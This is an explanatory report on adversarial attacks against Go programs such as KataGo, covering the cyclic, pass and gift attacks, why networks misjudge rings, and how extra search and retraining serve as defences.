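김 reports Shin's view that KataGo's pursuit of perfection can count against it, because it does not take bold risks when it is behind. This fits how KataGo learns. Its value head predicts results between copies of itself, so its training does not specifically favour moves that a human would find hard to answer. That may make KataGo less effective in handicap games, but it is different from confidently misjudging a position. Three games are also too few to measure Shin's chances, since the 95% interval for two wins out of three runs from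 9% to 99%.

### Ke Jie's claim

*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reports that Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that a human can now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be a fool and playing chaotic moves. His claim describes an exploit, because he attributes such wins to a bug and not to real strength. He said that people first used very weak programs to beat strong ones and then found that humans could do the same, even after giving the program nine stones.

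The weak program, the human imitators and the nine stones all match what is known of the cyclic attack, although the report does not name the attack. A win after giving nine stones would be strong evidence of an exploit. But the report includes no game record and does not identify the program's version or settings, so readers cannot check the claim from the report. Developers have trained newer KataGo networks to resist the cyclic attack, so a win against an older network would not show that the strongest programs are still vulnerable.

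Ke's description is also too broad if taken literally. Chaotic moves alone are not enough, since Wang and colleagues' crude baselines fail against even a little search. Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug in 2017. His claim is plausible because several later programs built on AlphaGo's methods misjudge rings, but he would still have had to get AlphaGo to form one.

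## Finding the cause of the misjudgment

KataGo may lose a ring of stones because its value estimates are wrong, because its policy head gave the saving move too little probability, or because the search stopped too soon. A tester needs the program's estimates from every turn of the game to tell these causes apart. If the value estimates are wrong, finding out why takes further experiments on altered positions and on networks with different architectures.

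### Estimates through a game

Wang and colleagues compared the win estimates of both players' networks turn by turn. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is usually over 99%, and often stays there until one move before the capture. If that estimate were accurate, KataGo would lose about one game in a hundred, but with 4,096 visits it loses about 97.

Some of this confidence is defensible. While a saving move still exists, a perfect player in KataGo's place would win, so 99% is wrong only as a forecast of how KataGo will play. Once the ring can no longer be saved, even a perfect player would lose. If the estimate stays above 99% in the few moves left before the capture, that is an evaluation error, regardless of what the policy head or the search did earlier.

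To summarise many games, Wang and colleagues plotted the prediction loss, also called binary cross-entropy. If a program gave probability p to the result that actually occurred, then

loss = −ln p

| Probability given to the actual result | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.005 | 5.30 |

In an even game between equal players, the loss should start near 0.69 and shrink as the result becomes clear. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's loss stayed well above the level for self-play games until about 40 or 50 moves from the end. Play often continues long after the ring is lost, so this may not mean that KataGo saw the danger more than one move ahead. Selecting only the games a program lost would raise the curve even if the program were accurate, because every upset counts as a bad forecast. The effect is small here because the adversary won nearly all the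 games.

An estimate can fluctuate before it collapses. In one randomly chosen game, the 2022 network's estimate rose and fell between moves 248 and 272, during a fight in which the players kept recapturing single stones, and then settled on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

The pass attack gives a cleaner measurement because the game ends almost immediately after the mistake. In the 250 sampled games, the 2022 network predicted a win with near certainty but nearly always lost. Its mean squared error was 49,742, compared with 3.18 for the adversary's much smaller network. These figures evidently refer to predictions of the final score, so the typical errors were about 223 and 1.8 points.

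### Two boards that differ by one stone

The estimates show when KataGo is wrong but not which feature of the board causes the error. Wang and colleagues therefore built pairs of positions, one with a complete ring and one with the ring broken or incomplete, and ran the network on both without search. They made each pair by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or by moving a stone one point. In one pair, from a game between a human and KataGo, changing one stone's colour alters the score by at most a point. The same groups live and die, and their liberty counts and the best next moves stay the same. Many KataGo networks still give the two boards very different values.

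This consistency check resembles ones that others have run on chess programs, and it suggests that the ring itself triggers the misjudgment. Wang and colleagues then looked for where the network begins to process the two boards differently. Each layer of the 2022 network produces 256 channels, and each channel holds one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. The activations for the two boards were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26, two of them over the whole board.

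The same two channels stood out in a pair that Wang and colleagues built by hand. They stood out more faintly in a third pair, where the ring was safe anyway. They did not stand out in a control pair, where the ring was already broken and the changed stone did not affect it. On the same ring, the two channels also differed between the 2022 network and a later one trained on ring positions.

These results link the two channels to rings, but they come from a small sample of three pairs and one control, and they do not show that the channels cause the error. Nobody changed the channels' activations to see whether the value estimate would recover. The 2022 network and the later one also differed well before layer 26. The differences grew gradually after about layer 11 and became pronounced around layer 16, and especially around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore say that layer 26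 may be where the problem shows most strongly rather than where it starts. The two channels might simply pass on an earlier layer's wrong judgment of who is winning.

### Causal tests on chess networks

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) goes further with Leela Chess Zero, using activation patching. The experimenter runs a network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, transfers some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, those activations help produce the output. The study uses a version of Leela that takes only the current board as input, which makes altered positions easier to create. KataGo also takes recent moves as input, so altering a stone could make the board contradict those moves.

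The obvious next experiment in Go would be to patch the two channels at layer 26 by copying them from the broken ring into the complete one. If this corrected the value, the channels would at least be part of the computation that produces the error. If the value didn't change, they would probably be a side effect.

A second possibility is that KataGo detects the danger to a ring in its middle layers but discards that information later. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports a similar pattern in Leela's policy network, based on reading out the move that each layer would choose. In some puzzles, the solution appears in the middle layers but not in the final output. The network's look-ahead works normally in these puzzles, but a learned preference for safe play overrides the result. Steering the activations away from that preference recovered most of the lost solutions. The comparison of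 activations cannot show whether KataGo discards the information or never detects the danger at all.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced Leela's internal modules with simpler components, few of which are active at once. This let them trace individual tactical considerations through the network and intervene on them. The method could in principle reveal how a Go network judges whether a group is safe, but their case studies concern chess tactics.

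### Counting liberties around a ring

The most detailed explanation comes from KataGo's developer, David Wu, in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that each layer combines information from a point and its immediate neighbours. Information from further away has to travel one step at a time. Wu suggests that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along connected stones:

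message from stone i to the next stone = liberties at i + message that i received from the stone before it

In a row of five stones that touch 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1 liberties, none of them shared, the middle stone receives a total of 1 from each side, adds its own 2, and gets the right answer, 4. Extra layers don't change this result, because the messages start at the ends of the row and there are no stones beyond them to send more. The method also works on groups that branch.

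In a ring of 16 stones around the edge of a 5×5 square, again with four liberties in all, the messages have gone once around in each direction after 16 steps. A stone with no liberties of its own has then received 4 from each side, for a total of 8. After 32 steps the total is 16. When two groups are trying to capture each other, the one with fewer liberties usually dies first. If the stones surrounding the ring have six liberties, the ring is therefore in serious trouble, but a count of 8 or 16 makes it look safe.

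To count correctly, the network would have to record which stones had already contributed. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores connected points without marking the ones it has visited. Such code works until the connections form a loop. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such shapes are very common in training.

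The best evidence for Wu's account comes from edited positions. He reports that breaking the ring removes the misjudgment, even if the group inside remains completely surrounded. It makes no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lie outside it or are shared with the group inside. The blog post's reason for doubting the explanation was that KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replies that this supports his explanation, since KataGo fails specifically when a large ring is present.

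But these tests show that rings trigger the error, not that the network double-counts liberties. Wang and colleagues give an example of KataGo misjudging a ring with one stone missing, where a count that followed only connected stones would stop at the gap. The network may treat the two ends as already joined, as a human player often would. KataGo also has layers that pool information from the whole board, so information need not always travel step by step. Wu claims only that the account is right in outline, and he puts his confidence in that at over 70%. A researcher in the same discussion mentions a group that had studied a problem related to liberty counting inside a Go network but had not got very far.

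A Go agent based on a language model also seems to judge liberties by rough local cues. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested it on 1,000 pairs of positions in which the same move left a group with exactly one liberty in one position but not in the other. The agent said that the move left one liberty in both positions for 58.1% of pairs, and it judged both correctly for only 14.6%. It apparently recognised features that tend to accompany a shortage of liberties but did not count liberties reliably. A language model is too different from KataGo for this result to support Wu's mechanism directly.

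Another explanation for some later attacks, suggested by a commenter on the blog post *Beyond the Board*, is that the collapse lies too many moves ahead for the network to detect, and the search explores those moves too little to find it. This helps explain why KataGo's search misses the danger, but not why the network without search gives such different values to two boards on which the same groups live and die.

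### Are convolutions to blame?

Wu's account could be tested with a network that can relate distant points directly. If the misjudgment comes from passing information between neighbouring points, such a network might avoid it. All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutions, and Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether another design would do better.

Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divided the board into patches of 2×2 points. Each layer could combine information from any patches, however far apart. They kept KataGo's inputs and output heads, and trained the program only on its own self-play games because games from a convolutional program could have passed on the same misjudgment. The final network had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train.

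A test of this kind is informative only if the program is strong. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, the transformer reached an Elo of about 3,877 with 32,768 visits in matches against KataGo networks, which is comparable to the strongest professionals. With 65,536 visits, it beat one professional, Yilun Yang (7-dan), and split two games with another, Ryan Li (4-dan). In the game it lost, it fell behind in the Flying Dagger opening, and Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch. Unlike KataGo, the transformer had not trained on specially chosen positions from this opening.

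The original cyclic adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained it further against the transformer for 409 GPU-days, and it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It still won by capturing rings, usually on crowded boards and with small groups inside the rings. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with a cyclic attack.

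Including the adversary's earlier training, the attack used more than four times as much compute as training the transformer it targeted. But the adversary loses to amateurs, so the extra compute did not make it a strong Go player.

As a control, Tseng and colleagues also trained a 10-block convolutional network by the same method. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so the weakness it exploited is not specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which may mean that transformers are slightly more resistant.

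The adversary also beat the transformer often on 13×13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues built a ring on an 11×11 board that it misjudged even with 512 visits. This is evidence against the explanation that 16 layers are too few to follow a ring across a large board, since there is less to follow on a small one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause, but allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might avoid the problem. It is more exact to say that the failure does not require convolutions, though they may still make it more likely.

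*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a larger benefit from combining the two designs. Its network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. The paper compared a ResTNet of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks to a network of ten convolutional blocks, using 24 games between KataGo and the cyclic adversary. Each network predicted who would own each point on the board at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black.

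| Test | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |

If the error is an average over the ring's points, a network that always outputs 0, meaning "don't know", would have an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong, while ResTNet was on average about as accurate as one that always outputs 0.

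The second row comes from 720 games, 30 from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary had trained against KataGo and did not train any further against ResTNet. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe against the original adversary, losing 2.5% of games, but it lost 78% after the adversary trained further. The transformer's games started from an empty board, so its rates are not directly comparable with ResTNet's, but the jump shows that testing a program against an attack designed for another is a poor measure of its safety. ResTNet's result is good evidence that the choice of network affects how well a program evaluates familiar rings, but weak evidence that ResTNet would resist a new attack.

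### Too few rings in training

Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. At 0.1%, about 57,000 of the 2022 network's roughly 57 million training games would have included such rings, so the network may well have trained on some. But they would hardly have affected its training. Even if the network had given the actual result a probability of only 1% throughout all of those games, they would have added less than 0.005 to its average prediction loss. Learning a rule that handles rings correctly would therefore barely reduce the loss, and it would use capacity that could improve the network's play elsewhere.

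When KataGo's developers started a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from ring positions, the network's estimates for many rings changed dramatically within two months. Wu takes this as a sign that rings had been much rarer in earlier self-play. Wang and colleagues similarly conjecture that the pass attack works because its positions are very different from those in self-play.

Self-play can also hide an error even when a ring forms. If both copies of the program treat a doomed ring as safe, neither may try to capture it, and its owner may go on to win. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may also discourage exploration, because the program always faces an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning. This may leave it with a method of judging groups that fails on rings.

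Ju and colleagues' convolutional network helps separate these two effects. It was trained on a million games between strong amateurs on the Tygem server, not on self-play. These players would presumably have captured a doomed ring when they saw one, yet the network still misjudged rings badly. The failure therefore doesn't require self-play, and a shortage of examples may be enough to cause it. However, this network was much smaller than KataGo's best ones, so it might have failed for reasons that don't apply to a superhuman program.

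Rarity does not fully explain the misjudgment either. Tseng and colleagues' later victims trained on many games with rings and still lost to adversaries that made rings of slightly different shapes, which a human would see as the same trick. The cyclic adversary trained on an enormous number of rings, and Wang and colleagues suspect that even it sometimes misjudges them.

A combination of two of the three explanations best fits the evidence: networks learn a rule for judging groups that works on almost all the groups in their training data, and rings are too rare there for training to replace it. Wu's liberty messages are one plausible version of this rule. A transformer could learn a different shortcut with the same flaw, so the results that count against convolutions as the cause do not refute the broader idea. The Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still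 lists circular groups among the things that Go programs struggle with.

If the network misjudges rings only because they were rare in its training games, adding enough of them should fix the problem. But if it adjusts its old rule separately for each kind of ring it is trained on, instead of learning a general rule, an adversary can keep looking for a kind that the training left out.

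## Using more search at decision time as a defence

A program can try to catch the network's wrong estimates by searching further before each move, instead of retraining the network. With unlimited search this always works, because the search reaches the end of every line of play and uses real results in place of estimates. Go's game tree is far too large for that, so how well search works depends on how many visits the program needs to find the line that exposes the error.

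### How long an unlikely move waits

Suppose KataGo is evaluating a move that lets the opponent capture its ring. The move's estimated value falls only if the search explores the reply that seals the ring in. A network that rates the ring as safe gives this reply a low probability and a poor value for the opponent, so the search explores it later.

The selection formula shows for how long. Let N be the number of visits to the position where the reply is available, p the reply's policy probability, and g the amount by which its value trails the opponent's favourite move. An untried move has a bonus of about αp√N. The favourite already has most of the visits, so its own bonus is close to zero. The search first tries the reply when the bonus makes up the gap:

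αp√N ≥ g, so N ≥ (g / (αp))²

With α = 1, this gives the following waits, in visits.

| Policy probability | g = 0.05 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.0001 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

The figures in the table are rough. The exploration constant that Tseng and colleagues list for KataGo starts at 1.0 and has a term that grows with the logarithm of the visits, which would lower the largest figures. If α rose to 4, for example, the million visits in the table would fall to 62,500. But N counts only the visits to one position, so if a tenth of the search passes through that position, the whole search needs ten times as many visits.

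A single visit may not be enough either. If the network also misjudges the position after the reply, the reply still looks worse by g, and the search makes its nth visit there only when N reaches about (ng / (αp))². The delay compounds along a sequence of unlikely moves. Suppose each move has a probability of 0.1 and looks 0.1 worse than the favourite. One such move alone gets its first visit almost at once. But if the last position in the sequence needs 10 visits before the search detects the danger, the three positions before it need, working backwards, 100, 10,000 and 100 million.

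Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, proved that search can take extremely long to find the best outcome under AlphaZero's selection formula, which has the same form as KataGo's. In their example, a player decides at each step whether to stop or continue. With twenty steps, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the next step gives 0.90, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end gives 1. The policy gives both choices the same probability. With an exploration constant of 4, their formula for the minimum search time implies that the search needs at least 2^256 rounds, or about 10^77, to find the best outcome. They print an even larger number, which does not follow from that formula. Trying every sequence of twenty choices would take about a million rounds.

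Their proof corrects and extends one from *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), in which Coquelin and Munos blamed the delay on too little exploration of branches that look bad at first. Their example is a worst case for a single player. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) uses it for comparison with another search method, but cautions that the comparison does not show which method is better for games with an opponent. In a real Go position, the policy head will give some moves in the refuting sequence a high probability, and the search will reach those quickly.

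### Win rates against a searching victim

Wang and colleagues' pass attack stops working once the 2022 network uses 32 visits, but the cyclic attack is far less affected by the added search. In these tests, the network did not have the patch against passing, and the adversary used 600 visits.

| Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 games | 99.6% to 100% |
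| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games | 96% to 98% |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games | 69% to 91% |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games | 58% to 84% |

The adversary's win rate clearly drops as KataGo's search increases from 4,096 visits to a million, but the further drop at ten million could be chance. More search evidently helps KataGo here, unlike in the games with lookahead pathology. But the adversary had trained against at most 131,072 visits, and its attack still worked against ten million, 76 times as many. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

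Tseng and colleagues propose judging whether such a decline is fast or slow by comparing how quickly a program's results improve with extra search against the adversary and against a fixed copy of itself. This comparison can be made roughly for the 2022 network. Over eleven doublings of KataGo's search, the adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% to 72%, which corresponds to a drop in its lead from about 620 Elo points to about 160. KataGo therefore gained about 40 points per doubling, compared with 150 to 250 in ordinary play.

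This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of search. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran the ten-million-visit victim on 1,024 parallel threads, which makes a search of a given size weaker. But Tseng and colleagues, testing later networks that had trained against the attack, also found that search helped less against the strongest adversaries than against a copy of the same network.

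### Finding the last saving move

The adversary's win rate could fall as KataGo searches more even if KataGo gets no better at judging rings. Wang and colleagues point out that when the victim searches more, the adversary's model of it becomes less accurate, and its play differs more from what the adversary trained on. A victim that searches more might also form fewer rings. They compare this to someone who dislikes mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, even if they are bad at identifying them.

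To avoid these problems, their Go expert examined ten games that KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the cyclic adversary. In each game, the expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, choosing positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. They then gave KataGo more visits and recorded whether the move it ranked first was right, wrong or inconclusive. An inconclusive move postpones the decision, usually by making a threat the opponent must answer.

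| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is zero by design because these are positions where KataGo made a mistake. The other rows are good evidence that search can correct the error, although the improvement is uneven. In one position, KataGo preferred a winning move at 50,000 visits but an inconclusive one at 100,000.

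Search can also correct the value estimate itself. Tseng and colleagues built a ring on an 11×11 board where Black is winning. Their transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average with 512 visits, but at 6.5% with 2,048.

Positions from games against the final adversary were much harder. Wang and colleagues took five random games that it had won against a victim with a million visits, and again found the victim's last chance to win. With a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times the search typical of computer tournaments, and at the speed above it would take more than four days per move. Five positions are too few to estimate how often a billion visits would fail, and the true rate could be as low as about half. But they do show that KataGo cannot rely on search alone to escape the attack.

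### Traps that lie further ahead

The final adversary's traps may be harder because they take longer to close. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 games that the earlier adversary had won against a victim using 1,600 visits, and 25 that the final one had won against a victim using ten million. In each game, they counted the moves from the victim's last chance to win until the ring was captured, assuming the adversary captured it as fast as possible. The average was 6.36 moves in the first group and 8.36 in the second. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014), though its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 moves.

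In six games of the first group, the capture came three moves after KataGo's last chance to play a winning move, compared with at least five moves in every game of the second group. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the six positions with the three-move delay using more search. KataGo found a winning move in two of them at 50,000 visits, four at 250,000 and five at 500,000. In the sixth, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million. Trying every sequence of three moves on a crowded board with 150 legal moves would take about 3.4 million visits, so the network's guidance barely reduced the search needed in that position.

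Part of the difference between the groups may come from which games the adversary won. A victim with ten million visits escapes the quickest traps, so those games never enter the second group. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect must be small because the adversary won most of its games (they give its win rate as 76.7% here and 72% elsewhere). But leaving the six quickest games out of the first group raises its average from 6.36 to 7.42, which closes about half the gap. The adversary began to produce slower traps regularly only late in its training curriculum, which is separate evidence that it learned them.

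Human players can delay the capture deliberately. When Pelrine beat the transformer program, he made sure that the groups surrounding the ring had many liberties, so the program could escape only by spotting the danger early. In a game against a later KataGo network, his final threat to the ring was also a natural move for another purpose. He suspects that this made the network less likely to search for a follow-up against the ring. The network played the losing move using 512 visits, and it chose the same move with 4,096.

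An attack without this flexibility is much easier to stop with search. In the gift attack, which Tseng and colleagues' adversary found against a later KataGo network, the victim needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating a board position. The loss always follows a few moves after the mistake. The attack also works only if the victim searches that part of the board enough to favour the gift but not enough to find its consequences. Pelrine could make the attack work against a victim without search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The trained adversary could make it work at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply beyond 1,024.

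Search can fail when a move's consequences appear only many moves later, even if there are few moves to consider at each step. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other has only one way to escape each time, so the chase runs diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but Go programs can misjudge them even with thousands of visits. KataGo avoids the problem with a hard-coded routine that reads ladders and gives the network the result. This takes far less computation than a general search, but developers can write such a routine only for a weakness they already know about.

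Wang and colleagues also built a position in which Black wins by connecting two black groups whenever White threatens to separate them. A human can see, without working through the possible orders of play, that this simple rule answers every threat. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because it has to follow the rule for so long without a single mistake.

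### Search by the adversary

Attackers can also search more, but the cyclic adversary gained nothing from using more than 600 visits, and extra visits did not raise the pass adversary's win rate against a victim with 8 visits. When the adversary's search predicts the victim's replies wrongly, more visits only reinforce the wrong result.

Most of the attack's strength comes from what the adversary's network has learned, not from searching further than its victim. Tseng and colleagues tested three adversaries against later KataGo networks that used 512 visits. The adversaries won 13% to 29% of their games without any search and 55% to 91% with 64 visits. One of them did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

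A more accurate model of the victim helps the adversary. An earlier cyclic adversary won every test game when it used the recursive search, but with a simpler model its win rate fell as the victim searched more. In that test, the extra search had protected KataGo mainly by making it harder to predict. Predicting only part of the victim's search can also help. Against a victim using 8,192 visits, a weaker version of the cyclic adversary tended to win more often as it simulated more of the victim's search, although the trend was uneven and each setting had only 48 games.

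If a tester raises the victim's visits and the adversary's win rate falls, the tester should repeat the test with an adversary that models the extra search. Otherwise the program may look safer than it is. Modelling the extra search takes a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues found the full recursive search impractical against victims with more than 128 visits.

### A card game with hidden information

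There is also evidence from outside Go that search makes a program harder to exploit. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studied Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions in which players cannot see each other's hands. The reigning champion, ByteRL, uses no search. Rubin's program has policy and value networks trained to imitate other programs. Before each turn, it considers many plans for the whole turn, samples possibilities for the opponent's hidden cards, plays out one reply for each, and chooses the plan with the highest average value.

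Rubin trained a separate attacker against a frozen copy of each program, repeating a published attack on ByteRL. The table shows the attackers' win rates.

| Program under attack | Average of last five tests | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search over 16 worlds | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search over 64 worlds | 69.3% | 74.5% |

The attacker trained directly against the searching programs, so this is a stronger test than reusing an attack designed for ByteRL. Both versions are still exploitable, since an even match would give 50%. Sampling more worlds did not make the program safer, but Rubin ran each attack only once, so the difference between 16 and 64 worlds may be due to chance.

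Rubin's program uses different networks from ByteRL as well as search, and Rubin did not attack those networks without search, so the comparison with ByteRL does not isolate the effect of search. Search did make the program stronger in ordinary play. Under competition time limits, one version won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, while the same network without search won 26.8%.

The conditions also differ between these tests. In the attack runs, the searching programs were stronger because they knew which cards were in the opponent's deck. In the 10,000-game match, the program had to guess the deck but could sample up to 384 worlds, and Rubin did not test how well that version resists a trained attacker. Rubin also notes that a searching program about even with ByteRL in direct play lost 28 points less often to its attacker, but the two results came from different versions of the program.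 The version that played about even sampled 64 worlds and did not know the opponent's deck, while the version under attack sampled 16 worlds and did know it.

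## Retraining the program and testing the repair

Extra search does not correct the network's wrong estimates, so KataGo's developers and outside researchers have also changed the program and its training. These changes largely stopped the attacks that prompted them. Testing whether the repaired program can resist other attacks requires an adaptive attack, in which researchers train an adversary against the repaired program, either from scratch or by continuing its earlier training.

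### Three standards for a repair

Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for judging a program's resistance to attack. The first is that the program should not lose through mistakes that a human would avoid. They imagine an observer who knows where the program will go wrong and can hand individual decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The observer picks the moments because otherwise the person would have to predict the program's mistakes or outplay it throughout. The word "deliberately" excludes lucky habits. For example, beginners often waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can accidentally spoil an adversary's plan, but they stop doing this as they improve.

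The second standard is how much compute a winning attack takes. For a program π,

cost_p(π) = the least compute that trains an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of its games against π

where the adversary may use no more computation per move than π does. At p = 0.5, the cost cannot exceed the compute that went into π, since another copy of π would win half the games. If the attacker can copy π's weights, the cost at that level is zero. Every successful attack sets an upper limit on the true cost, but nobody can try every possible attack. A tester can therefore show that a program is cheap to beat, but not that it is expensive to beat.

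The third standard is recovery with extra search, measured against how much the same search helps the program beat a fixed copy of itself.

### A rule against early passing

The simplest repair is a patch by Wang and colleagues that forbids KataGo to pass while it can still move outside its own pass-alive territory. The patch stopped the pass attack completely but made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues report that the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. This is a loss of about 30 Elo points, which chance is unlikely to explain.

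The patch changes which moves the program may play but does not change the network. The value head still gives wrong estimates for positions where a pass would lose, so anyone who uses its estimates for another purpose gets the same errors.

The rule also forbids passing when passing is right, as in the seki positions that one adversary learned to set up. An exception for seki would fix this, but the program would have to recognise seki reliably, which requires judging which groups can survive.

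The rule caused a different problem when Tseng and colleagues used it to stop new adversaries from learning the pass attack. It made training games longer, and one adversary learned to prolong them with repeated captures and recaptures until they reached a limit of 900 moves. Training scored these games by the board as it stood, so the adversary could stall in a position that counted as a win only if play stopped there. Tseng and colleagues then counted games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. The share fell to zero when they made the penalty larger than the one for the worst ordinary defeat.

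### Starting self-play games from ring positions

KataGo's developers already taught the network about positions that self-play rarely reaches by starting some training games from them. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an early experiment in which KataGo trained for a week on games that began from a single hard Go problem that other programs failed to solve. By late 2023, about 14% of the main run's self-play games started from specially chosen positions, including ones from the Flying Dagger opening.

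In December 2022, the developers applied the method to the cyclic attack. They started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was under way, and the value head learned from the results as usual. The share of these games later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other ring positions that the network misjudged.

The original cyclic adversary soon began losing nearly all its games. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that the May 2023 network beat this adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search. With 32 visits, the network won all 50 games in a smaller test. The usual test of a repair is to replay the known attack, and by that test the problem was nearly solved.

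Wang and colleagues then trained the same adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against networks that had learned from the ring positions. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 33%) with 100,000 visits. The adversary still captured rings, but it now built them along the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

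The repair did make the attack harder. The original adversary had reached a 94% win rate against the patched 2022 network after 1,206 GPU-days of training from random weights, while this one needed nearly as much additional training to reach 47%. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make attacks on KataGo take an impractical amount of compute, a possibility tested on the following year's networks.

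### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. They wanted to find a non-cyclic attack, so they started one adversary from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings. After 1,697 GPU-days of further training, it won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits. It used the gift attack, which relies on the rule that no move may recreate an earlier board position.

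In a simplified example, three points lie in a row beside a group of the adversary's stones. The group has one eye and will die unless it makes a second. The victim has a stone on the middle point and could connect that stone to its others by playing on the right.

| Move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | empty | victim | empty |
| The victim plays on the left | victim | victim | empty |
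| The adversary plays on the right, capturing both stones | empty | empty | adversary |
| The victim retakes in the middle, capturing one stone | empty | victim | empty |

The last row is the same as the first. If nothing else on the board has changed, the rule forbids the victim's recapture. The adversary then fills the middle point, the left point becomes its second eye, and the whole group is safe. The victim had no reason to offer the two stones, because even a legal recapture would only restore the starting position.

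If the victim can first make a threat elsewhere that the adversary has to answer, the board changes and the recapture becomes legal. The attack therefore works best when the victim has few such threats.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, follows one of these games. By move 24, the victim estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when the gift was still harmless, and kept doing so. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, after which any gift there would save the adversary's group. The victim made such a gift at move 344 and another on the left at move 366, and it lost by 10.5 points.

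In the discussion below the blog post *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that changing the repetition rule does not change the network's outputs in these positions, even though its inputs include the rule and a marker on each point where the rule forbids a move. The rule almost never affects who is winning, and similar shapes occur in ordinary games where the gift is harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from those harmless cases.

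The repair probably did not cause this blind spot, since Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions. Training on rings had not affected the error, and nobody had noticed it until an adversary began from a different starting point.

### The networks of December 2023 and May 2024

The December 2023 network also remained vulnerable to rings. Tseng and colleagues trained Wang and colleagues' newest adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days, replacing its victim with newer KataGo networks as the developers released them. The resulting adversary won 65% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, perhaps because fewer kinds of ring still fooled the network after its training.

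In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this adversary and the gift adversary to the training games. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third ring adversary against the May 2024 network. It made larger, more elongated rings and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

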